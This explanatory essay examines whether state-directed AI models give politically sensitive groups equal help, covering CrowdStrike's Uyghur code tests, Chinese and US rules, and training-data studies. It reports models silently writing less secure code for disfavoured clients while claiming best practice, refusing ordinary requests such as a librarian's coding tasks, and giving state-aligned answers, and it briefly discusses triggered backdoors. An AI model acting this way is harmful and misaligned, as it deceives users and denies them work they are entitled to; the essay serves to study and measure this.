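# Can government-directed AI systems be trusted to help politically sensitive groups equally well?

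## What do "government-directed" and "equal-quality help" mean?

Suppose a programmer asks an AI model to write a login system for a football fan club's website, then asks for the same system for an organisation of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people of north-western China whose political activists the Chinese government treats as separatists. Passwords need the same protection in both cases. The American security company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) that it tried a very similar pair of requests on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and found far worse security holes in the Uyghur version.

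Several governments now set conditions on the output of AI language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers offer many of these models worldwide, so one government's rules can affect people in other countries. Whether these models help everyone equally well, including people and organisations that the government considers opponents, is a question of both politics and measurement. Most of the evidence comes from Chinese models, though other governments also try to influence model output.

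### How a model comes to answer as it does

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in billions or trillions of examples, mostly text from the internet. After each error, the training software adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it responds. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often rewarding answers that human raters prefer. A political requirement can enter at either stage, through the text that developers collect or the answers they reward, and it ends up in the weights, where nobody can read it.

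Two further layers affect the answers without changing the model's weights. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before the user's message, for instance that the model is a coding assistant for a bank. A service filter is a separate check on questions or answers that runs in the provider's app or interface. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines models with a chat window, web access and content checks.

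The distinction matters for testing because anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and, as Stanford HAI points out, run it outside the developer's app. The filter no longer applies there, but the effects of fine-tuning remain in the weights. Questioning DeepSeek's app and running the downloaded weights therefore test different things. CrowdStrike ran the weights for this reason. The think tank CEIAS cites another study that tested DeepSeek-R1 this way and found censorship in the model itself, not only in the product around it.

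### Ownership, law, purchasing and pressure

Government direction means state influence on a model's behaviour through ownership, law, licensing, purchasing terms or informal pressure. These differ a lot in strength, and a developer can face several at once.

A government that owns a stake in an AI company may have little control over it, even though ownership looks like the most direct form of government direction because an owner can appoint managers and set their aims. Some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined a funding round of nearly $16 billion for DeepSeek, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. But The Business Times, in *China's DeepSeek closes over 50 billion yuan funding with unusual deal structure* (2026), reported in June that DeepSeek required investors to put their money into a partnership managed by the company's chief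 executive, Liang Wenfeng. Such an investor has a claim on profits and perhaps some influence, but that falls far short of choosing the model's answers about Taiwan.

Legal content rules bind both private and state-owned developers. According to *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), China's rules for generative AI require conformity with state ideology and bar politically sensitive content. The think tank The Future of Free Speech rated China's framework the weakest for free expression among the jurisdictions it compared. *Position* (2026), a paper on the political misuse of training methods, lists reports of governments in Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran intervening in models or trying to develop models in line with their own agendas.

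A government can also act as a customer. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires US federal agencies to write two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", into their contracts for language models. A vendor that refuses to correct a breach can lose the contract. Agencies may also ask what a vendor changed to comply with another government's rules. The Department of Energy (2026) has since issued guidance on the principles for its own purchasing. The contract terms do not apply to a vendor's other sales, but a company that would rather maintain one model than two may change it for every customer, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether it had.

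Informal pressure is the loosest form of government direction. American lawyers call it "jawboning", which Kazaryan and Haek describe as using informal government pressure to shape or suppress speech while avoiding the usual constitutional scrutiny. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent demand letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after three chatbots ranked Donald Trump last of five recent presidents on antisemitism. His press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, cites a consumer-protection law and the possible loss of a legal shield for online platforms. No statute required the companies to rank presidents in a particular way. Such pressure does not have to be consistent. Platformer noted in *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* that Representative Jim Jordan had earlier demanded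 information from 16 technology companies to learn whether the previous administration had pushed them to censor their AI products. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission came closer to regulation by asking for comments on a proposed policy statement about companies that train models to produce "ideologically motivated distortions" (Calvert 2026, *Chilling Political Dissent*).

Private owners have political aims too. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with from Grok, his company's model. Such changes may be just as bad for the user, but they are not government direction unless a state backs them.

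The Chinese government's direction of DeepSeek does not prove that the government caused DeepSeek's model to write bad code for Uyghurs. Models from government-directed developers also make plenty of mistakes for ordinary reasons, and CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained its model to write insecure code. Models whose developers answer to no censor can also reproduce a censor's preferences. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a study by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models, most of them American, for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 14% of requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 34% of requests about countries with restrictive ones. The researchers sent these requests from Australia, mostly to computers in the United States, where,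 for example, Thailand's law against insulting the king has no force. The Board said that it could not determine the cause from outputs alone. Training data may be one cause. Fortune (2026) reported on a study in *Nature* which found that Chinese state-controlled media gets into the data and can influence how models answer questions about China, which means a state can affect a model's answers without instructing its developer.

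### Equal-quality help as a comparison

Looking at one answer cannot settle whether help is equal. Equal-quality help is help on the same task that is, on average, equally willing, accurate, complete and safe whoever asks or benefits. To measure it, a tester picks a quality measure Q, where higher is better, and compares a group g with a neutral client on the same tasks:

gap(g) = average Q for g − average Q for the neutral client

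A gap of zero means equal help by that measure, and a negative gap means worse help for the group. Q might be the share of requests that the model answers, or the share of the programs it writes that contain no serious security flaw. A model can do well on one measure and badly on another, so anyone who claims equal help has to specify Q.

When the question is about politics, a harmless named client, such as the fan club, makes a better comparison than a prompt that names no client. Testers sometimes use the latter, but the gap then mixes the effect of naming the group with the effect of adding any extra words, which can be large. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) gave models a system prompt with the biography of a research librarian and then set them programming tasks. On Claude Opus, an American model, average correctness fell from 0.92 to 0.67,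 and most of the fall came from 12 of the 60 answers that contained no code. Librarians are not a politically sensitive group, so government policy does not explain the fall.

The librarian result also shows that how a tester counts refusals can change the size of the gap. The gap is large if answers without code count as failures, but most of it disappears if the tester looks only at the code the model wrote, even though a fifth of the requests got no code.

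Refusal is the form of unequal help that users can most easily see, and a user who is refused can go elsewhere. The causes of a refusal are harder to see. In the Oversight Board's study, some models declined to write a flyer criticising Xi Jinping or Mohammed bin Salman, citing a general policy against criticising named leaders, but wrote the same flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. The Board warns that a model's explanation for a refusal is not reliable evidence of what caused it.

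State-aligned answers, which repeat a government's official position as fact or leave out what that government censors, are harder to spot. *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, distinguishes this guidance of opinion from simple censorship and reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the guidance. The US standards agency NIST, in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. NIST belongs to a rival government and boasts of American dominance in its announcement, so the figure needs support from other sources. Readers who know the subject or check a second source can catch these answers.

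Silent quality loss is worse help without a refusal or a warning, and it is the hardest kind of unequal help for a user to notice. In CrowdStrike's Uyghur scenario, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a web app that worked, but anyone could open its admin panel without logging in. When CrowdStrike asked for a payment script for a Tibetan financial institution, the model put secret values in the code and produced invalid PHP, yet wrote that the script followed "PayPal's best practices". A user will soon find that an invalid script doesn't run, but a user without security training has little reason to suspect a working app. Even an expert who finds the flaw can't tell from it alone whether the client was treated unequally, because the same model also writes flawed code for football clubs. Showing unequal treatment requires making the same request for different clients many times and comparing the answers.

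### The topic, the user and the client

Suppose three people use the same model. The first asks what has happened in the detention camps in Xinjiang, which is a politically sensitive topic. The second is a Uyghur student who wants help with a sorting algorithm and never mentions politics. Here the sensitive element is the user's identity. The third is a Swedish contractor building a membership database for a Uyghur association, so the sensitive element is the client. The model could treat any one of them badly and the other two well.

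Research covers these unevenly. Most studies vary the topic, as the Oversight Board and NIST did, because political questions are easy to write and the answers are easy to compare with a known official line. Fewer studies keep the task fixed and change the client. CrowdStrike's test is the best known of these, but even it mixes the categories. Its additions to the prompt include "run by Uyghurs", which names a client, and "in the context of the South China Sea disputes", which is closer to a topic.

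Nearly all tests of whether a user's identity affects a model's help rely on descriptions of the user. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) compares code from a neutral prompt with code from models told that they were assisting a developer with a certain nationality, gender and level of experience. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) reports less accurate answers for users with less education or weaker English. Neither study concerns groups that a government disfavours. Real users also rarely state their ethnicity. They reveal it, if at all, through the language they write in, their name, their location or months of stored conversation, and a model might react quite differently to those signals than to a description. There is therefore least evidence about users like the student with the sorting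 algorithm.

### Percentage points and chance

Reports of these comparisons mislead surprisingly often. Suppose a tester requests 100 programs for a neutral client and 100 for a disfavoured group, and finds serious flaws in 20 of the neutral client's programs and 30 of the group's. The group's flaw rate is 10 percentage points higher, or 50% higher in relative terms, because 30 is one and a half times 20. If the tester counts secure programs instead, the number falls from 80 to 70, a relative fall of only 12.5%. The relative change therefore depends on what the tester counts, even though the gap is 10 points either way. CrowdStrike described a rise in flawed code from 19% to 27.2% as "almost 50%", but the rise is 8.2 points, or 43% in relative terms.

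The next thing to ask is whether the 10 points could be luck. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt gives different programs on different runs. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing test results, two runs of a single model can give scores further apart than the published difference between rival models. The standard error measures how much a result would typically bounce around if someone repeated the test. For the example it is

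√(0.20 × 0.80 / 100 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 100) ≈ 0.06, or about 6 points.

A significance test then estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large if the model treated both clients alike. Here it would happen about one time in ten. Researchers conventionally want less than one in twenty (5%), so this result would not count as significant. The help may still have been unequal, because the data fit a true difference anywhere from about 2 points in the group's favour to 22 points against it. With 400 programs for each client and the same flaw rates, chance would produce a difference this large only about once in a thousand tests.

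This calculation treats every program as independent, which usually understates the uncertainty. If the 100 programs are really 20 tasks run five times each, one awkward task can distort five results. *evalci* cites work in which accounting for such repeats made the standard error more than three times larger than the usual figure. Miller, in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), recommends computing differences question by question when comparing two models. The same method works for two clients, by subtracting the neutral client's score from the group's score on each task and averaging the differences. Hard tasks are hard for both clients, so their difficulty largely cancels out. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds a check that compares two samples from the same model under identical conditions. If the method finds a gap between them,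 something is wrong with the method.

Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a model treats 20 groups exactly like the neutral client, and a tester checks each group at the 5% threshold. On average, one group will still show a significant gap. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. CrowdStrike tried 121 combinations of client and context, enough for about six false alarms at that threshold even if the model treated every client equally. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so with 20 groups, a gap would count as significant only at the 0.25% level instead of 5%. This stricter threshold will miss some small gaps that are real. Alternatively, the tester can run a wide search first, then retest only the groups that stand out, using new tasks.

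## What do governments require of AI models?

When a model gives one group worse help than another, its developer may have been following government instructions. Outsiders can partly check this, because the main Chinese and American requirements are public. China's requirements are more detailed, down to how many test questions a company must write, and they apply to services for the general public. The American requirements are conditions that federal agencies set when they buy AI models.

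### China's Interim Measures

China's basic regulation on generative AI is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued it with six other agencies, and it took effect that August.

Article 2 limits the Measures to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They don't cover a university or company that develops a model or uses one internally, as long as it doesn't offer a service to that public. Services run from abroad are covered if they do. If one breaks the rules, Article 20 lets the CAC call on other bodies to take "technical measures" against it, which presumably means blocking.

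Article 4 sets the content rules. Its first clause requires services and their users to uphold the Core Socialist Values, twelve values promoted by the Communist Party, including prosperity, harmony and patriotism. The article then prohibits several kinds of content. Some, such as the promotion of terrorism, are illegal in many countries. Others are much broader, such as content that harms "the nation's image" or undermines national unity and social stability. The Measures contain no test for distinguishing criticism of a policy from an attack on national unity, so developers have to guess what is allowed, and the penalties give them a reason to be cautious.

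The second clause of the same article, however, requires developers to take effective measures against discrimination, including by ethnicity, faith, nationality and region, when they design algorithms, choose training data, optimise the model and run the service. On a literal reading, a developer would breach Chinese law if its model wrote worse code for Uyghurs because they were Uyghurs. The clause doesn't mention political opinion, although its list is only illustrative, so an exiled opposition party has a weaker claim to protection than an ethnic association. Even the association's claim is uncertain, because officials who regard it as separatist could apply the first clause instead, and Article 4 has no rule for deciding which clause prevails.

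A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, retrain the model to correct the problem and report to the authorities (Article 14). If a provider finds a user doing something illegal with the service, it must respond with steps such as a warning, limited functions or suspension, and report that too. Disfavoured groups therefore risk more than poor answers, because a user who asks for help with a banned cause could be suspended and reported. Inspectors can demand explanations of a model's training data and labelling rules (Article 19), and regulators can suspend the service in serious cases (Article 21).

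### Filing and the technical standard

Article 17 also requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the state. The phrase is broad enough to cover any general-purpose chatbot. Companies submit their paperwork through the provincial branch of the CAC, and the CAC publishes lists of the services that have completed the process.

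The Measures set no pass mark for the assessment. Technical Committee 260, which writes China's cybersecurity standards, set one in February 2024 in TC260-003, available in English as AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*. It covers the safety of the training text, the model and the service around it. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a full national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025, builds on that document and covers the same three areas in much more detail. It took effect on 1 November 2025.

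The letters GB/T mark a standard as recommended, not compulsory. But the introduction lists filing, testing and evaluation as the standard's purposes, so a company that ignored it would have to convince the regulator in some other way. Companies subject to the standard, including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax, helped draft it, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

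The standard turns the legal prohibitions into 31 types of risk. Eight, including harm to the national image and incitement of separatism, concern the Core Socialist Values and largely repeat the first clause of Article 4. Nine concern discrimination, including by ethnicity and belief. The rest cover commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of individual rights such as privacy, and inaccurate or unhelpful content in sensitive services such as medical advice.

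### How a company turns the rules into a model

Before a company collects training data from a website for a chatbot in China, it must check a random sample of the site's content. If more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not use the site at all. It repeats the check after collection. Because the rule applies to whole sources, a Uyghur exile news site with separatist content on 6% of its pages would be excluded entirely, including its recipes, obituaries and football reports. The company then filters the remaining data using keywords, classifiers (models that sort text into categories) or human reviewers. In the final assessment, at least 96% of items must be acceptable in a manual check of 4,000 or more, and at least 98% in a software check of a larger sample.

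The standard divides fine-tuning examples into those that teach the model to do tasks and those that teach it to answer safely. The company checks a sample from each batch of task examples, but a reviewer must approve every safety example. The rules for writing safety examples should cover all 31 risks, although full coverage is optional in the assessment.

The company also writes banks of test questions and updates them at least once a month. The main bank needs at least 2,000 questions, including at least 50 for each political or discrimination risk. Two smaller banks test refusals, one with at least 500 questions the model should refuse and the other with at least 500 it should answer. The standard suggests using test questions to improve the model as well as to grade it, so a company can train its model on the kind of question it will later be tested on.

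To pass, the model has to meet three thresholds:

- At least 90% of its answers to a sample of 1,000 or more questions from the main bank contain none of the 31 risks.
- It refuses at least 95% of a sample of the questions it should refuse.
- It refuses no more than 5% of a sample of the questions it should answer.

Each refusal sample contains at least 300 questions. If each has exactly 300, the model must refuse at least 285 in the first sample and no more than 15 in the second.

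The last threshold, surprisingly, limits censorship by refusal. The questions that a model should answer have to cover China's political system, image, ethnicity, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a company can't pass by training its model to refuse every question about China. It needs a model that discusses the history of Xinjiang without producing anything on the list of risks, and the easiest way to get one is to train it on the official account. Together, the thresholds therefore probably encourage state-aligned answers over refusals on many topics, though testing is needed to show how models actually answer.

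If some of these subjects are irrelevant to a specialised model's field, the company may leave them out of the questions the model should answer, but must then include them in the questions it should refuse. The developer of a coding assistant could decide that ethnicity is irrelevant to programming and train the assistant to decline questions about it. The standard does not address cases where a user asks for a login page and names an ethnic group only as the client, though a model trained to avoid the subject might well react to the name.

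The 90% threshold also applies to the model's raw output, because the standard defines "model-generated content" as what comes directly from the model, before any other processing. A company could not meet the threshold by putting a strict filter around a model that has had no political training. It has to train the model to comply, so the political training stays in any weights it publishes.

The standard also requires each company to compile a library of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering and update it weekly. The library must include at least 200 keywords for each of the eight political risks and at least 100 for each of the nine discrimination risks, 2,500 in total, and the company has discretion over the rest. The running service must screen what users type, through keywords, classifiers or other means, and suspend users who keep entering prohibited material. Keyword filters are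 crude, so an ordinary request for a membership database could trigger one if it mentions an exile organisation whose name is in the library. But each company compiles its own library, and the standard includes no list of names.

CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translates Chinese policy documents, considers it unclear how closely companies will follow the standards while rushing to develop new models. The thresholds describe what a company must be able to show an assessor, so they are weaker evidence of what any given model does.

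### What the Chinese rules leave out

Neither the Interim Measures nor the standard orders worse technical help for any named group. None of the 31 risks concerns code written for a client the government dislikes. Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires steps to make output more accurate and reliable, and the standard requires developers to make answers more helpful to users. The standard also requires regular inspections for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. A model deliberately trained to write insecure code when a prompt contains the word "Uyghur" would clearly have such a backdoor.

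The assessment would probably miss such a model anyway. Its discrimination questions test whether an answer contains discriminatory content, and a web app with an unlocked admin panel contains none. It sets no threshold for helpfulness, and the assessor only checks that the company has technical measures to improve it. None of the assessment methods compares a model's results on the same task for different clients, so a Chinese model could pass every test in the standard and still give Uyghur organisations worse code.

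Published rules can't show whether officials also give private instructions. CSET has noted that China's standards body recently became less transparent, and companies receive guidance that outsiders never see. Still, a claim that the state ordered bad code needs other evidence, because the published rules are weak evidence against it. The rules are consistent with bad code being an accidental side effect of political training.

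It is also unclear how the rules apply to published weights. The Measures regulate "services" and define a provider as someone who offers generative AI services, including through programming interfaces. Publishing weights doesn't obviously count. The standard covers models that run on a user's own device, but it assumes an official product that the user activates through official channels and that receives updated keyword lists whenever it goes online. A Swedish contractor who runs downloaded weights on a rented server has no official product to activate and receives no keyword updates. On the most natural reading, the Measures don't apply to the contractor, or to a developer that publishes weights but offers no service to the public in mainland China. However, a company like DeepSeek, which also runs a public chatbot, has to train a compliant model for the chatbot anyway, and making a second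 version for export without the political training would be extra work.

In 2026 China added rules for particular kinds of AI service. *Китай ужесточает контроль над ИИ* (2026), an article in the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, describes measures by five Chinese agencies on services that imitate human interaction. The measures took effect on 15 July, and large developers had already begun switching off their AI characters. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports tougher enforcement, driven by labelling requirements for AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors. The 2023 Measures are still part of the framework, according to *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), a September report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

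Xinhua also reported that, in one national campaign, authorities removed more than 5.6 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts. The stated targets were false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to minors. None of these is openly political, although "false information" can be stretched to cover dissent. The CAC also reported that the services Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot had tightened their review of training data and output, so the pressure on developers continues after the filing.

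A user who got worse help would have a hard time in court. In *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, Yablonskaya (2026) describes an opinion from China's Supreme People's Court under which providers of generative AI software are liable for harm only if they are at fault. A Uyghur association whose website was hacked through a flaw in AI-written code would therefore have to show that the provider was at fault, as well as that the code was flawed.

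### What American agencies require of the models they buy

The US approach starts with government purchasing. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", directing agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", a model must be a nonpartisan tool, and its developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers.

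The second principle has an important exception: developers may build in such judgments if the user prompts them or can readily find out about them. A company that publishes the values it trains into its model might therefore comply, while a company that trains in the same values without publishing them would not. The order is also less neutral than its wording suggests. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) explains that the order names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example of the ideological bias that agencies should avoid buying. The order offers no comparable example from the political right, so vendors have a fairly clear hint about which answers might lose them a contract.

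An order to agencies doesn't bind companies directly, so the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-26-04 in December 2025 to turn the principles into contract terms. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. For every language model, they have to request an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way for users to report bad answers. They can also ask about system prompts, content filters, training done outside the United States and the results of bias tests, including tests that compare pairs of prompts on political topics. The memorandum advises agencies to avoid demanding the model's weights where possible.

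It does not cover national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles there. Agencies don't have to apply it to models they obtain under free open-source licences, but they should still check those models before use. It expires after two years unless the Office extends it. It also says that the principles fit some products better than others, and that truth-seeking will probably matter more than ideological neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. The same is presumably true of a coding assistant, so the American rules on ideological neutrality have little to do with whether everyone gets secure code.

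Agencies have written quite different contract terms to implement the memorandum. The Department of Energy adopted one of the stricter versions in May 2026. Unless a user asks for a particular perspective, the model's answers must not favour or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint. The contractor must test for "systematic ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias", using paired prompts where feasible, and fix any serious bias at its own expense. If it fails, the department can withhold payment, suspend functions or end the contract. The clause covers subcontractors at every level, but contracts for running the department's laboratories and other large sites are exempt for now.

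Of these official texts, the Energy Department's clause comes closest to a test for equal-quality help. "Demographic bias" could include writing worse code for one ethnic group, and paired prompts are the right tool for finding it. But the clause sets no sample size or pass mark, and it doesn't mention the quality of technical work, so the contractor could meet it by comparing only answers about taxes and immigration.

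The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that agencies across the government use, ended up with softer wording. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), was open for comment in March. According to the lawyers Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), a June revision contained a framework of "Unbiased AI Principles", and its obligations applied throughout the supply chain, even to developers who had not signed the main contract. Will (2026) reported in August, in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had objected to parts of the draft, including the principles.

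GSA's final clause took effect on 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, found that it mostly dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to build a model that answers factual questions accurately and objectively. In effect, GSA kept the truth-seeking principle almost word for word but no longer requires contractors to meet most of the neutrality principle.

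The government can still test models for neutrality. It may run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and it may suspend use of a model at any time. The June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had fixed the problem. Contractors must also report within seven days any change that materially increases bias or makes the model perform worse. Companies have a lighter written duty under the final clause than under the draft, but it is harder for them to predict what might get a model suspended.

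### Can purchasing terms affect models sold to everyone?

A content law such as Article 4 applies to everyone who offers a service to the public, and a company can avoid it only by leaving the market. Purchasing terms bind only companies that choose to sell to the government. M-26-04 expressly does not address the regulation of AI use outside federal agencies. The order does not stop an American company from selling the public a chatbot that gives openly left-wing or right-wing answers.

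Critics of such terms argue that the distinction matters less in practice than in law, because a company that wants to maintain only one model will fit it to its most demanding customer. The federal terms are also vague enough to encourage caution. If "other factors determined by the Government" can lead to suspension, a developer's safest choice is a model that never gives an answer an official might dislike. Terms that pass down to subcontractors can also apply to a developer whose model is only one part of someone else's product.

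A vendor can usually satisfy the terms without retraining its model. The Office of Management and Budget's list of useful controls includes system instructions that an agency adds to the developer's, so a company could give federal customers a special system prompt and leave the public version unchanged. GSA also narrowed its clause, which weakens the pressure on vendors. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause doesn't apply where a contractor uses a language model only in its internal systems. Its duties now pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data, and a contractor that loses an order for cause pays decommissioning costs of no more than 25% of the order's value. Constitutional law also gives companies some protection. In 2013 the US Supreme Court struck down a condition on AIDS funding that required recipients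 to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because it reached beyond the programme the government was paying for.

The reply seems stronger on the written terms. Developers can meet these with a system prompt, whereas the Chinese standard tests the model's raw output and so pushes political requirements into the weights. The reply is less convincing about informal pressure, because a company that also faces subpoenas and demand letters may not want to be seen keeping a separate "woke" version for the public. A direct test would compare the public version of a model before and after its developer signed a federal contract, and look for changes that rival models did not show over the same period.

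### Russia, the United Arab Emirates and India

Other governments rely less on detailed technical standards for political content. One of Russia's best-known chatbots, GigaChat, comes from Sberbank, a bank in which the state owns just over half the shares. Since March 2022, Article 207.3 of the Russian criminal code has punished people who spread "knowingly false information" about the armed forces, with up to 15 years in prison in the most serious cases. The article applies to people and sets no refusal rates or test questions for models, nor does it limit over-refusal as China does. A developer therefore has to work out for itself what its chatbot may safely say about the war in Ukraine, and it has good reason to be more cautious than a written standard would require.

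The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, develops the Falcon models and has released many of them as open weights. Ownership alone isn't evidence that Abu Dhabi has shaped Falcon's answers. But if a government directs a model through ownership instead of published rules, outsiders have no official list of forbidden topics to check the model against and must test it to find any political limits.

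India briefly tried something closer to licensing. On 1 March 2024 its technology ministry issued an advisory telling online platforms to get government permission before offering undertested AI models to Indian users. It withdrew that requirement two weeks later, after start-ups complained. The replacement advisory kept an instruction that AI models should not permit bias or discrimination or threaten the integrity of elections. As in China, the rule against discrimination comes with a political one, with no test for either. An advisory has much less legal force than a statute, but a platform that needs the ministry's goodwill may treat them much the same.

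The main instruments compare as follows.

| Instrument | Who is bound | What is required | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: Interim Measures (2023) | Providers of generative AI services to the mainland public | Core Socialist Values, no prohibited content, measures against discrimination | CAC and other agencies, through filings and inspections |
| China: GB/T 45654-2025 | The same providers, as a recommended standard | At least 90% safe answers; refusal of at least 95% of forbidden questions and at most 5% of permitted ones | The provider, regulators and outside evaluators |
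| US: Executive Order 14319 and M-26-04 (2025) | Federal agencies, and vendors through their contracts | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality | The agency that buys the model |
| US: Energy Department clause (2026) | The department's AI contractors and subcontractors, with exceptions | Neutral default answers, bias tests, free repairs | The contractor, with results to the department on request |
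| US: GSA clause (2026) | Contractors selling language-model products under GSA contracts | Reasonable efforts to give accurate, objective answers | The government, through its own automated tests |
| Russia: criminal code, Article 207.3 (2022) | Anyone who spreads information publicly | No "knowingly false information" about the armed forces | Police and courts |
| India: revised advisory (March 2024) | Online platforms and intermediaries | No bias, discrimination or threat to elections | The technology ministry, with no set test |

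## How do political requirements change a model's behaviour?

Political content can enter an answer through the training text, the fine-tuning or the service around the model. China's published rules cover all three, but not a fourth route, the model's estimate of who is asking. A filter around the model usually produces a refusal or an error message that the user can see, while a slant in the training text can end up in a model's weights even if its developer never wanted it.

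### Training text

A government that controls its country's newspapers also controls much of the text available for training models in that country's language. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) traces the effect of this control on models through five studies of China and one of 37 countries.

The researchers collected about 730,000 Chinese articles that the state had scripted or selected. They looked for long stretches of the same wording in the nearly 190 million Chinese web pages in CulturaX, a public training dataset. They found matches in 1.64% of the pages, about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among pages containing certain political keywords, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would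 still collect most of this text.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested the companies' models indirectly. They gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of the general Chinese web.

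To test cause and effect, the team continued pretraining Llama 2, an American open-weight model, on different sets of Chinese text. After only 6,400 state-scripted articles, almost 80% of the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web pages also made its answers more favourable, but less so. After 64,000 scripted articles, its answer to whether China was an autocracy changed from calling the country autocratic to calling it democratic.

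The team also asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about Chinese politics in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants, who did not know which language each answer came from, judged the answer from the Chinese version more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time. The last study covered countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourably four American models described its government in that language compared with English. The researchers later got similar results with newer models.

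The 37-country result is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways that could affect what people write online. The Llama experiment is better evidence of cause, but Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how closely it resembles commercial training. They also measured how favourably models describe governments, not how well models help a government's opponents. Still, the study shows that a state can influence a foreign company's model without regulating the company. China's rules on training data probably strengthen the effect in Chinese models by excluding sources critical of the state, though the experiment only tested adding state media, not removing critical sources.

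### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change how a model responds to a subject without removing what it learned about that subject in pretraining. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, studied this in nine small open-weight models, eight from Chinese developers and one from Microsoft.

Frank first checked whether the models' internal activity distinguished politically sensitive questions, such as those about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, from harmless ones. A simple classifier separated the two perfectly in every model, but that means little because it also separated questions about food from questions about technology, and even questions with randomly shuffled labels. Frank then trained the classifier on five sensitive topics and tested it on a sixth. Its accuracy ranged from about 94% to 100% across the models. It was 99% for Microsoft's model, so a model's internal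 activity can distinguish a sensitive topic even if the developer didn't train the model to censor that topic.

The models' answers differed much more. Human reviewers classified the answers of four models to sensitive questions in Chinese, and one answer could fall into several categories:

| Kind of answer | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek's R1-7B | Zhipu's GLM-4-9B | Microsoft's Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
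| Propaganda | 94% | 78% | 0% | 9% |
| Accurate | 3% | 0% | 88% | 34% |
| Evasive | 12% | 41% | 3% | 59% |
| Factual errors | 22% | 34% | 0% | 19% |
| Refused | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% |

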